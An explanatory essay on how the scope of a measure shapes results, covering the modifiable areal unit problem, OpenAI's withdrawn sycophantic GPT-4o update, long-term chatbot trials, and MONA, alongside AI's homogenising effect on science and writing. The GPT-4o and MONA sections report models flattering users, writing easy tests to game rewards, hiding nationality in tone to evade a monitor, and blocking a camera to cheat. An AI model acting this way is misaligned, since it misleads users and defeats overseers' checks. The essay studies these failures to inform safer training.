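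In the simulations, the average correlation rose with larger zones for some pairs of variables and fell for others, including this one. This only partly supports the claim, often made in textbooks and expected by both Robinson and Wong, that correlations get stronger as zones get larger. When both variables were equally clustered, so that similar places lay next to each other to the same degree, the average hardly moved. The spread of possible results reliably grew with zone size, but strong clustering kept it smaller because merging neighbours that are already alike loses little information. An analyst can therefore judge in advance whether a result is likely to be fragile, but usually not which way it will move.

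### How exposed political science is

Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*, examined five years of articles in two leading journals. In the *American Political Science Review*, 124 of 221 empirical articles used a spatial unit such as a county or district, and Lee and colleagues could name a plausible alternative unit for 53 of them. In the *American Journal of Political Science*, 114 of 251 used a spatial unit, and 59 of those had a plausible alternative. Across both journals, nearly a quarter of the empirical articles could in principle have reached a different result with other reasonable boundaries. This does not mean that a quarter of them are wrong, and Lee and colleagues reanalysed only two studies.

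One of those two concerned the 2016 Brexit referendum. The original analysis, which used small statistical regions, linked votes for Brexit to economic hardship, measured by import competition, and to the arrival of immigrants. With the next larger official regions, which other studies of Brexit also use, import competition no longer had a statistically significant link to the Leave vote in some models, and areas with more immigrant arrivals were significantly less likely to support Leave.

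Lee and colleagues correlated population density with the Democratic share of the 2020 presidential vote, separately for each state and for several kinds of unit. The correlation was usually positive, but its strength varied greatly with the unit. Across congressional districts, it ranged from almost −1 in Idaho to almost 1 in Minnesota and Louisiana. Idaho has only two such districts, so its correlation was almost certain to be extreme. The variation across counties is more informative, because counties are numerous and their boundaries are old.

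Rankings of inequality can also change with the unit. Suppose two countries each have four provinces of equal population. Average incomes are 10, 30, 10 and 30 in the first country and 15, 15, 25 and 25 in the second. The first country is more unequal across provinces. If each country then combines its first two provinces into one region and its last two into another, regional incomes are 20 and 20 in the first country and 15 and 25 in the second, so the second is more unequal across regions. A political scientist who wants to know whether rich regions will resist sharing taxes with poor ones should use whichever unit bargains over the taxes. A ranking that uses provinces for one country and regions for another reflects differences in boundaries as well as incomes. Dong Wook Lee and Melissa Rogers proposed measures in 2019 that adjust for the size of units, but as Lee and colleagues point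 out, these need a lot of data and suit only questions that are not about a particular level.

### Remedies and their limits

Data on individuals are the best remedy for the ecological fallacy, and would have answered the question Robinson's colleagues were really asking. Analysts often cannot get such data because census and health agencies publish totals for areas to protect people's privacy. Even with individual data, the modifiable areal unit problem remains whenever a variable describes a place. A person has no population density or level of inequality, so a researcher studying how density affects voters must still decide how much of each voter's surroundings to count. Some researchers define a separate neighbourhood around each person from the nearest 50, 100 or 500 households, which avoids official boundaries but still requires choosing how many households to include.

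Among epidemiologists, Robinson's warning grew into what *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* calls "individualistic primacy", the belief that associations between individuals are intrinsically closer to the truth. The belief is well founded for some questions. For example, asbestos in a neighbourhood harms only the residents who are exposed to it. But smaller units can mislead too. Residents under the same state law are not independent evidence, just as test questions about the same passage are not, and an analyst who treats them as independent may find an effect that isn't there. Lee and colleagues say the same of any unit smaller than the one at which the cause operates, and add that errors in recording where people live matter more when zones are small.

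The preferred remedy is to match the unit to the process being studied. Studies of homicide in Mexico's drug conflict show when this works. Some researchers argue that violence depends on whether the same party controls the municipal and state governments. Party control applies to a whole municipality, so the municipality is the right unit for counting homicides. Others argue that inequality leads to the formation of militias because large landowners control the municipal police, which also supports using the municipality. A study that links inequality to homicide without proposing a mechanism has no such reason to choose the municipality, since inequality exists at every level above a single household. Cai and Hao's more practical version of the rule is that a crime map meant to guide police patrols should use precincts if the police send out patrols by precinct.

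Many processes have no obvious unit, or involve several at once. Unemployment, for example, depends on a family's circumstances, the local bus service and the national interest rate. Some researchers avoid the choice by laying a regular grid over the map. Grid squares have no connection to politics, which guards against manipulation but also leaves no reason to prefer one grid to another. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, merging the cells of a grid into larger squares, or shifting the squares by one cell, changed the estimated effects. In one set of these tests, nearly a third of the pairs of grids gave an effect that was statistically significant with one grid but not the other, though no pair gave significant effects in opposite directions.

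When several units remain plausible, analysts can run the same analysis on all of them. Wong recommends reporting the whole range of results, which modern mapping software makes fairly easy. Agreement between two maps is strong evidence if theory leaves only those two, such as counties and school districts, but shows very little if thousands of grids are plausible. Only 14 articles in the two journals tried at least one alternative. Cai and Hao attribute such neglect partly to lack of expertise and time, and partly to analysts who know about the problem but assume its effects are too small to matter.

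Disagreement between maps is sometimes informative. Mennis argues that a result found at only one scale may indicate the scale at which the process works, though random data can also produce significant results at some scales. Wong mentions scholars who see no problem at all, arguing that different processes work at different levels and should give different results. Their argument is reasonable for some scale effects, including Robinson's, where settlement explains the state figures, but it is weak for the city with four quarters, where both maps have the same level of detail and an analyst would need some reason, such as a river or a bus network, to prefer one.

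### Choosing a scale as a political act

Electoral boundaries are an extreme case, because they affect who governs as well as what analysts find. Suppose 50 voters live in five districts of ten, and 20 of them support the smaller of two parties. If each district has four of these supporters, the party wins no seats. If three districts have six each and the other two have one each, it wins three of the five seats with 40% of the vote. Drawing boundaries to gain an advantage like this is gerrymandering, which the British teaching site Geographical Referencing Learning Resources describes as an instance of the modifiable areal unit problem. The United Kingdom tries to prevent it by having an independent commission review its boundaries.

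In 2005 the geographer Nathan Sayre argued that scale is partly a feature of observation, meaning the grain and extent that a researcher selects, and partly a feature of the world, meaning the distances and periods over which processes operate. A flood affects a river basin whether or not anyone maps it, and a hydrologist who studies only one bank of the river leaves out something real, though Brian and Catford treat scale only as a feature of observation. Census tracts are almost entirely a feature of observation, and an official could redraw them without residents noticing. Municipal boundaries are both, since people invented them and they now determine which police force answers a call. When legislators move one, they change the process itself as well as the statistics about it.

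In 2005, Christopher Brown and Mark Purcell argued that no scale of political decision-making is inherently better than another. The outcome depends on who gains power when decisions move to a given scale, and on what those people want. People in politics often treat one scale as naturally better anyway, and Brown and Purcell used the term "local trap" for the assumption that local decisions are inherently fairer or greener than those made at larger scales.

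In the Brazilian Amazon, "local people" never had a single set of interests. In the 1980s, rubber tappers in the state of Acre, who needed the forest standing, were in conflict with ranchers who wanted to clear it. Foreign environmental groups allied with the tappers and pressured international development banks. In 1988, a rancher's family had the tappers' leader, Chico Mendes, murdered. The federal government later set aside large reserves where tappers could work and ranchers could not clear the forest. Handing all decisions to the nearest town could easily have favoured the ranchers.

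This doesn't mean national or global control is better. Brazil's national government promoted roads and ranching in the forest during the 1970s. Local people often know more about a place and have to live with the results, which are good reasons to involve them, but these reasons apply to some decisions more than others. For example, a town may consult all its residents before voting to discharge its sewage into a river, yet ignore the people who live downstream.

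Anyone who claims that one scale is privileged has to give a reason relevant to the question. For an explanation, the reason would be a process that operates at that scale, such as a flood in a river basin or a police force in a municipality. For a decision, it would also have to cover who bears the effects and who gets a say. "Individuals are what really exist" does not settle how dense a neighbourhood is, and "the community should decide" leaves open which community. If the reason supports several scales equally well, the honest course is to publish the result for each, including any scale at which the finding reverses.

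## The GPT-4o update that pleased users at once and served them badly

A user's rating covers only what has happened by the time the user gives it, so it has a boundary in time, much as a census zone has one in space. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT, after trial users had responded well to it. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them without good reason.

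### What OpenAI knew and what it believed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of the company's two accounts, describes how the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

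OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and fresher training data. Adding the signal was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

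Before the launch, OpenAI ran its standard sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the checks for launching a model specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of signal that the update had added to training, and a model trained to get approval will tend to do well on such a test.

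OpenAI is an authoritative source on these events, but its explanation of them is tentative. It believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so generally. Neither account describes an experiment that removed one change at a time.

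The company also suspects that changes that each looked beneficial alone did harm when combined. Its engineers test many small adjustments separately and then combine them. Suppose the primary signal favours a candid reply over an agreeable one by 3 points, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 1.2 points. The candid reply still leads by 1.8 points with any one change and by 0.6 with any two, but with all three the agreeable reply leads by 0.6. Each change would pass its own test, so to catch the problem engineers would have to test the combination with a measure that can detect sycophancy.

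In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier the same week, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But users had the update for less than a week, and neither account reports on them afterwards. OpenAI established that quick approval had missed a serious fault in the model's replies, but not that the users who approved came to regret it, which a reversal by delay would require.

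There is some evidence from another company's chatbot that approval and later regret can go together. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude to find those that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common kind of severe risk appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. However, among conversations with user feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it and said that the words were not really theirs. These data don't show how many of the approving users changed their minds, and people who leave feedback may be unusual. Sharma and colleagues also allow that some people may want to defer to a chatbot.

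### One reply judged over ten weeks

Suppose a user asks whether to quit a job after a bad day. An agreeable reply earns 1 point now, because the user feels supported, but costs 0.2 points a week for the next ten weeks. A candid reply earns 0 throughout. If each week counts for δ times as much as the week before, the agreeable reply is worth

1 − 0.2(δ + δ² + … + δ¹⁰).

The two replies tie when the sum in brackets equals 5, which happens when δ is about 0.87.

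| Weight of each week relative to the week before | Value of the agreeable reply | Better reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | Agreeable |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | Agreeable |
| 0.8 | 0.29 | Agreeable |
| 0.9 | −0.17 | Candid |
| 1 | −1.00 | Candid |

A weekly discount factor of 0.87 gives an event a year away less than a thousandth of the weight of one today, and few people would plan their own lives that way. If agreeable replies win in practice, it is probably because nobody records the later weeks, not because a developer has decided that they hardly matter. Without discounting, the agreeable reply has a value of 1 − 0.2n if the record stops after n weeks. It leads by 0.4 after three weeks, ties after five and loses after that.

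Training from human feedback usually ends the episode at the reply, so n is zero and changing the discount factor would make no difference.

The result also depends on the size of the later harm. If the agreeable reply did 0.05 of harm a week, the total would be only 0.5, and the agreeable reply would still score higher than the candid one at every discount factor up to 1. A longer horizon therefore favours candour only if agreeable replies do enough harm later, which is an empirical question.

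### Alignment myopia

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) make the general case for longer horizons in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*. They use "alignment myopia" to mean a narrow focus on what users prefer in the moment. They argue that training on such preferences assumes that those preferences reliably indicate what will benefit people over time. That assumption becomes riskier as people return to the same chatbot for months, because small effects on their skills, relationships, moods and sense of control can accumulate. Ratings reflect the immediate benefits but little of the accumulated harm.

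One of their examples is a year-long study of cancer specialists, in which early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise. A specialist rating the AI's help on any one day would have had little reason to rate it poorly. Denton and colleagues do not claim that training on short-term preferences is the only cause of such losses. They also cite long-term benefits, such as the confidence people can gain by rehearsing a difficult conversation, so evaluating a chatbot over a longer period will sometimes make it look better.

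A developer who measures results over a longer period but still measures the wrong thing may reinforce the original problem. This can happen with recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see online. Early versions were designed to maximize clicks and likes. When platforms saw that these often conflicted with users' longer-term interests, many turned to long-term measures, but typically chose ones such as whether users kept coming back, which people with a harmful habit also do.

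### Trials that followed users for weeks

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom were randomly assigned to versions of a language model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and companionable. The researchers set the warmth by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity at different strengths, which is harder for users to override than a written instruction. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

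In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. A developer relying on first impressions would have overestimated the later advantage nearly threefold, but would still have correctly identified the warm versions as more engaging. If the decline continued at the same pace, the lead would vanish after about eleven more sessions, though habituation may level off.

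Other measures moved in the opposite direction. People given warm versions were sadder when conversations ended than people given cold ones, and the difference grew over the month. Their interest in seeking AI companionship in future also rose by about 6 points relative to the cold group. Yet they gained no detectable benefit in emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues estimated that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would grow sadder at parting while liking the model less.

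A later trial tested sycophancy directly. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot were asked to have 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three chatbots used the same earlier version of GPT-4o with different instructions.

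Session after session, people who used the sycophantic chatbot felt better understood and found the conversations more helpful than people who used the neutral one. Over the three weeks, however, they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. The analysis suggests that the chatbot made other people seem less understanding by comparison.

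This is closer to a reversal by delay than the GPT-4o case is, but the effect is small and was found on an exploratory measure. The trial found no significant difference in intellectual humility or in how well participants felt other people understood them, and their mood was no worse than with the other chatbots. The researchers also chose topics where flattery was likely to do harm, so the effect might be smaller in everyday use.

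The two trials suggest different remedies. Kirk and colleagues detected that the appeal of warmth faded by asking about engagement again later. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants felt more understood by the chatbot over time, so asking the same question for longer would have made sycophancy look even better. The harm appeared only when the researchers asked about other relationships. Both trials were also short. If harm typically built up as slowly as in the ten-week example, a three-week trial would still favour the agreeable reply.

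### Feedback after the outcome

Developers could also ask people to judge a reply after acting on it. People often act on what chatbots tell them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking with it for 20 minutes.

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE that collects two ratings of a conversation. Users give the first just after a conversation on a subject such as travel or shopping. They give the second when they open an email, such as a hotel confirmation, that is on the same subject and shares enough words with the conversation. Eight people used BITE for two weeks and gave both ratings for 71 conversations, on average 44 hours apart.

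Participants changed their rating of trust in 40 of those conversations, lowering it in 32 and raising it in 8. One participant, an estate agent, confidently repeated ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy to colleagues, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Trust was the only one of five measures that changed by a statistically significant amount, and only narrowly (p = 0.045), and eight people are too few to show how often such revisions happen. The email is also only a rough sign that the user has acted. The study does show that people can give this kind of feedback during ordinary work, though 69% of the recorded conversations were about homework, which is quite different from personal advice.

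Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and exposing people to bad advice to train a model is hard to justify. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the outcomes instead. In its main experiment, a chatbot advises a shopper who cannot see the products' details. A second language model plays the shopper, decides what to buy, and rates the chatbot only after being told whether the product meets the shopper's needs. *RLHS* defines the shopper's benefit as the discounted sum of rewards after the conversation, so the chatbot's reply affects that benefit only through what the shopper does next.

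Having shoppers rate the chatbot after they learn the truth removes an incentive to mislead them. A false claim that a television has an 8K screen can raise the rating if shoppers give it before buying, but is more likely to lower it if they already know the claim was false. Liang and colleagues argue that the method can work even when the simulation is inaccurate, as long as the chatbot's words cannot influence what the simulation reveals about the product.

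They then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people across ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirements, and buyers could then return it.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
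| Value of the choice (from −1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were nearly tied, so a test that stopped there would have given no reason to prefer either chatbot. The difference was large once people knew the outcome, but they learned it within the same session, and it concerned a fact with a right answer. Advice about whether to leave a partner can't be checked against a product sheet, and a simulator would have to predict months of the person's life. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that simple simulations may be inadequate when consequences unfold over many stages.

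### Objections to rewarding distant outcomes

Later outcomes have many causes. A user who feels worse after a month may have lost a job or had the flu, and people who are already lonely may talk to chatbots more. Random assignment solves this when researchers compare whole versions of a chatbot. By a standard calculation, they need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one on social satisfaction (0.2 standard deviations).

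Training on such outcomes is harder than testing with them, because the developer also needs to know which replies to reward. A participant who completed the three-week trial had at least 84 exchanges with the chatbot, and the developer cannot tell from a single score at the end which of them mattered. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this as a credit-assignment problem and suggest several partial solutions. The least demanding is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to later well-being, such as offering sympathy without endorsing a doubtful belief. A more demanding one is to train a model to predict how a conversation will turn out from its early part. The most demanding is to collect later reports and compare whole conversations. The first two depend on links that researchers still have to validate.

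Collecting later reports also raises privacy concerns, since a company would have to keep asking people about their health, relationships or careers. Anderson and colleagues propose that users opt in, and that developers use the reports first for evaluation, and for training only once the reports have been validated. They note that companies already train on measures that may affect people's long-term well-being, without checking for such effects. This is a good argument for measuring later effects, but a weaker one for training on the measurements before anyone knows how reliable they are.

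Another worry is paternalism, because someone has to decide what counts as doing well in ten weeks' time, and people disagree about how much comfort, ambition or independence makes a good life. A company could also excuse almost any reply by claiming that it will benefit users in the distant future, which nobody will ever check. Anderson and colleagues would therefore leave ordinary chatbots as they are and add an optional mode aimed at long-term well-being. Users could choose whether the chatbot carries out requests, thinks problems through with them or challenges them, and could overrule its objections.

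An optional mode may not reach the people who would benefit most. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people briefly tried all three chatbot styles without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. A developer could respect their choice and still tell them what the trials found. Asking users later whether they regret a decision would also be less paternalistic than imposing the company's idea of a good life.

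Even a user's later judgement is an unsafe target if the chatbot can change it. A system rewarded for the user's satisfaction a month later could raise it by giving good advice, but also by lowering the user's expectations or discouraging them from asking friends for a second opinion. Training would reinforce whichever behaviour raised the score. The rise in demand for AI companionship in the trial by Kirk and colleagues shows that repeated conversations can change what people want. If a developer added a monitor to catch manipulation, a system that planned many steps ahead would also have an incentive to evade it.

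### A far-sighted judge and a short-sighted learner

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to take the future into account without rewarding an AI system for controlling it. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. MONA sets γ to zero and adds an approval score A, so the system maximises only r₀ + A. An overseer, either a person or another model, sets A by predicting how useful the action will be, and must do so without waiting to see what the action leads to.

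In the ten-week example, an overseer who expects a loss of 0.2 in each of the ten weeks would give the agreeable reply an approval score of −2. Its total would be 1 − 2 = −1, so the candid reply would score higher even though the learner's horizon is a single step. The learner would gain nothing by making the user more dependent in week six, because the overseer has already set the score. It could still gain by misleading the overseer about its current reply.

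The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score through a series of actions that its designers would not want, none of which would be enough alone. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in three artificial settings. In the two that used language models, they gave the ordinary and short-sighted learners the same rewards.

In one experiment, a language model earned reward first for writing correct tests for a program and then for writing code that passed them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, which made the second reward easy to get. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better programs.

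In another, a model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had set up the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. The ordinary learner began to describe applicants of some nationalities in a more negative tone and used the tone to decide, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. With MONA, changing the nationality on an application made no difference to the decision.

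In the third setting, a simulated agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. An agent that blocked the camera could push in a second box and score twice. Heath (2026) re-examined the released results for a neural-network version in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

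These successes depended on approval that ignored actual outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed model finish the loan task and used its result as the approval score, the hidden signals about nationality returned. They therefore object to hindsight feedback. Liang and colleagues, who use such feedback, warn that a chatbot can manipulate predictions made before the outcome. Both concerns are justified, but in different circumstances. Revealing the outcome in the shop exposed the chatbot's lies because it measured what the buyer really needed, whereas the outcome in the loan task rewarded discrimination. A developer choosing between the methods has to decide whether to trust the measure of outcomes or the overseer's predictions more.

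MONA also lowers performance, because it rules out good strategies that the overseer can't recognise as well as bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a blunder and later called it brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. An overseer that judges strategies poorly can also leave a system unable to do its job. When Heath replaced the ideal overseer with one learned from examples, the best agent still never cheated but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so much of the shortfall may come from too little training.

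MONA would not have prevented the GPT-4o failure, because sycophancy can earn its reward in a single reply, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method cannot fix that. Training chatbots on single replies is already short-sighted in the way MONA requires, but MONA also needs a far-sighted overseer, and a user clicking a thumbs-up is not one. Overseers could become more far-sighted by learning from trials lasting weeks which kinds of reply tend to serve people badly, without tying any reply's score to what later happened to a particular user. But if developers revised those lessons after every release, they would gradually bring back the dependence on outcomes that MONA is meant to remove. Farquhar and colleagues leave open how much of that dependence is safe.

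## AI assistance that helps individuals and narrows the group

Someone who rates a chatbot's short story sees only that story and can't tell whether a thousand other users received much the same one. Research on scientists and writers suggests that AI often improves each person's work while making the group's work more uniform. The evidence is stronger for writing than for science, because researchers studying writers can randomly assign who gets to use AI.

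### Scientists who use AI

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, January 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It left out computer science and mathematics, where most papers that develop AI methods appear.

The researchers identified papers that used AI by training a language model to recognise titles and abstracts from AI journals and conferences, then running it on the whole collection. Experts labelled a sample of 1,320 papers by hand, and the model scored 0.875 out of 1 against their labels on a measure that penalises both missed papers and false alarms. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total. Many used older techniques for finding patterns in data, so the results are mostly not about chatbots. The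 method also misses any use of AI that isn't apparent from the title or abstract.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior researchers who used AI led their first project after about 7.3 years, 1.37 years sooner than those who did not.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used a second model to represent each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from a field, found the average position of each batch, and recorded the range as the distance from that average to the farthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times for each field. In one dimension, for example, papers at positions 0, 2, 4 and 10 have an average of 4 and a range of 6. If the last paper moves to 6, the average becomes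 3 and the range falls to 3. Because one unusual paper can determine the range, they also measured how evenly papers were spread, and AI papers were more concentrated by that measure too.

The median range of topics was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, and the range was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Hao and colleagues describe this as AI shrinking the range of topics, but they compared AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. Using batches of equal size also leaves out the extra papers that adopters publish. Three thousand AI papers could easily cover a wider range of topics than a thousand ordinary ones. Science as a whole narrows only if AI draws scientists away from topics they would otherwise have studied.

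The study also measures engagement between scientists by how often papers that cite the same earlier work cite one another. If five papers cite it, there can be at most ten citations among them, so two citations would give an engagement of 20%. Engagement was 22% lower among papers that built on the same AI paper than among papers that built on the same non-AI paper. Yet the papers citing a single AI paper covered 3.46% more ground than those citing a single non-AI paper, so someone who followed up one AI paper at a time would see no narrowing. The narrowing across AI papers as a whole probably occurs because they start closer together, so the areas around them overlap.

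Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause. Nobody assigned scientists to use AI, and well-funded laboratories may both adopt it early and publish more anyway. The career analysis also counted anyone with a single AI paper as an adopter, which can exaggerate the advantage. If 0.75% of papers used AI by chance, a scientist with 3 papers would have about a 2% chance of counting as an adopter, and one with 30 papers about a 20% chance. Prolific scientists would be overrepresented among adopters even if AI did nothing for them. The advantage remained when the researchers compared people with similar early careers, which makes this problem less worrying but does not rule out differences in ambition or funding.

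Data availability may also confound the link between AI use and narrowing. Scientists used AI most on topics with plenty of data, while a topic's popularity and funding made almost no difference to how much they used it. Papers on data-rich topics might span a smaller range with or without AI.

AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to have broadened research rather than narrowed it. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that after its release, basic research on proteins with no known structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. AlphaFold supplied the missing data, which gave scientists who choose topics based on available data a reason to study a wider range of proteins. Early drug development has not yet shown the same shift.

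### Diversity as more people use the same AI

In fiction, the finding goes back to a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser. According to the summary in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), story ideas from an AI model raised the judged creativity of individual stories but made different writers' stories more alike.

In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) studied how this effect grows with the number of users. They collected about 4,400 short stories and scientific hypotheses under eleven arrangements, ranging from people working alone to an AI model doing everything. One task was to explain why stars might be disappearing from the sky one by one. Three sample answers from people involved an illusion, a passing cloud and energy-stealing aliens, while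 three from the AI model all involved dark matter drifting across the galaxy.

Nguyen and colleagues define a group's diversity as the average difference between two answers picked at random, so a single answer has no diversity at all. Suppose a share x of people use the AI. Two random answers both come from non-users with probability (1 − x)², both from users with probability x², and one from each with probability 2x(1 − x). The group's diversity is therefore

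D = (1 − x)²H + 2x(1 − x)M + x²A,

where H is the average difference between two non-users' answers, A is the average difference between two users' answers, and M is the average difference between a user's answer and a non-user's. Average quality simply moves in a straight line from the non-users' level to the users' level.

If H and M are both 1 and A is ⅓, the formula simplifies to D = 1 − ⅔x². These values are close to the study's results when people copied answers from one model.

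| Share of people using the AI | Share of the full quality gain | Diversity | Share of the full diversity loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.99 | 1% |
| 25% | 25% | 0.96 | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.83 | 25% |
| 75% | 75% | 0.63 | 56% |
| 100% | 100% | 0.33 | 100% |

Early in adoption, an AI assistant seems to help its users with little downside. A company that gives one to a tenth of its staff will barely notice any loss of variety across the whole staff, but it could still detect the problem by comparing the users' answers only with one another, which measures A directly.

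The first users can increase diversity. The curve starts with a slope of 2(M − H), which is positive if AI-assisted answers differ more from human answers than human answers differ from each other. Several of the curves that Nguyen and colleagues measured peaked at partial adoption when the AI drew on multiple models.

Most of the study simulated adoption by mixing answers from separate groups. In a further test, participants chose whether to accept the AI's answers, and half did. Diversity was 0.84 of the level for people working alone, almost exactly the 0.83 predicted by the simulation. Quality rose by 24%, slightly less than predicted, and people spent 40% less time.

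The loss depends heavily on how people use the AI. Three annotators sorted batches of 20 hypotheses by whether they expressed the same idea, without knowing who had written them.

| How the answers came about | Distinct ideas in 20 answers |
|---|---|
| People alone | 7.5 |
| Copied from one AI model | 1.8 |
| Copied from a mix of ten models with varied personas | 7.2 |
| One model suggested ideas, people wrote | 7.7 |
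| The mix suggested ideas, people wrote | 8.5 |

These averages cover only two tasks, so the small differences mean little, but variety clearly collapsed with a single copied model. Using a mix of models restored nearly all the variety, and so did having people write the final answer. In the larger study, however, the stories people wrote from one model's ideas were slightly less diverse than those people wrote alone.

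Li and colleagues studied which part of the work a person should do by passing stories through six stages of planning, writing, reviewing and revising, with a different person or AI model at each stage. Human judges rated stories from all-AI chains as more creative than stories from all-human chains, but the all-AI stories were less diverse. Adding one person as the planner raised diversity and kept creativity at the all-AI level. Having a person revise the story also raised diversity but lowered creativity. The AI models tended to keep and elaborate what they were given, which may be why an unusual human plan survived the later stages.

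### Paying writers to be original

Participants in experiments like these often have little reason to care whether their work resembles anyone else's. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) gave some participants a reason to care. They ran two randomised trials and published their main hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. In the first, 200 people wrote a short story of 250 to 350 words. In the second, 400 people wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera.

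Half the participants in each trial wrote alone, and half had to consult a chatbot at least once. Jo and Raghavan also split each half by how participants could earn a bonus. Some expected a bonus if their text ranked among the most original. The others expected one if their text met a standard of technical quality, such as clear organisation, regardless of how many other texts met it.

Jo and Raghavan measured similarity by comparing each text with every other text from the same condition, using seven models that convert text into numbers. The chatbot's first drafts were very similar, and many of its stories began with a narrator waking up somewhere. Participants changed these drafts a lot, but their final texts were usually still more alike than those of people writing alone (significantly so in 19 of 28 comparisons across the two trials).

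In the camera trial, chatbot users who expected a bonus for originality wrote more diverse pitches than those who expected one for quality, on six of the seven measures. On four general-purpose measures, the originality bonus offset 66% to 79% of the extra similarity that the chatbot caused under the quality bonus, though the margins of error were 35 to 51 percentage points. On two measures designed to capture style, it offset only 8% and 28%. In the smaller story trial, most of the differences between the two bonus groups were in the same direction, but none was statistically significant.

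People who wanted to be original still used the chatbot but kept less of its wording. In the camera trial, the median share of three-word sequences traceable to the chatbot was 67% under the originality bonus and 87% under the quality bonus. Careful prompting seemed to help less than rewriting. In the story trial, the originality group spent up to 50% more time composing prompts, with little benefit. People with more experience of AI tended to keep more of its text, so experience alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

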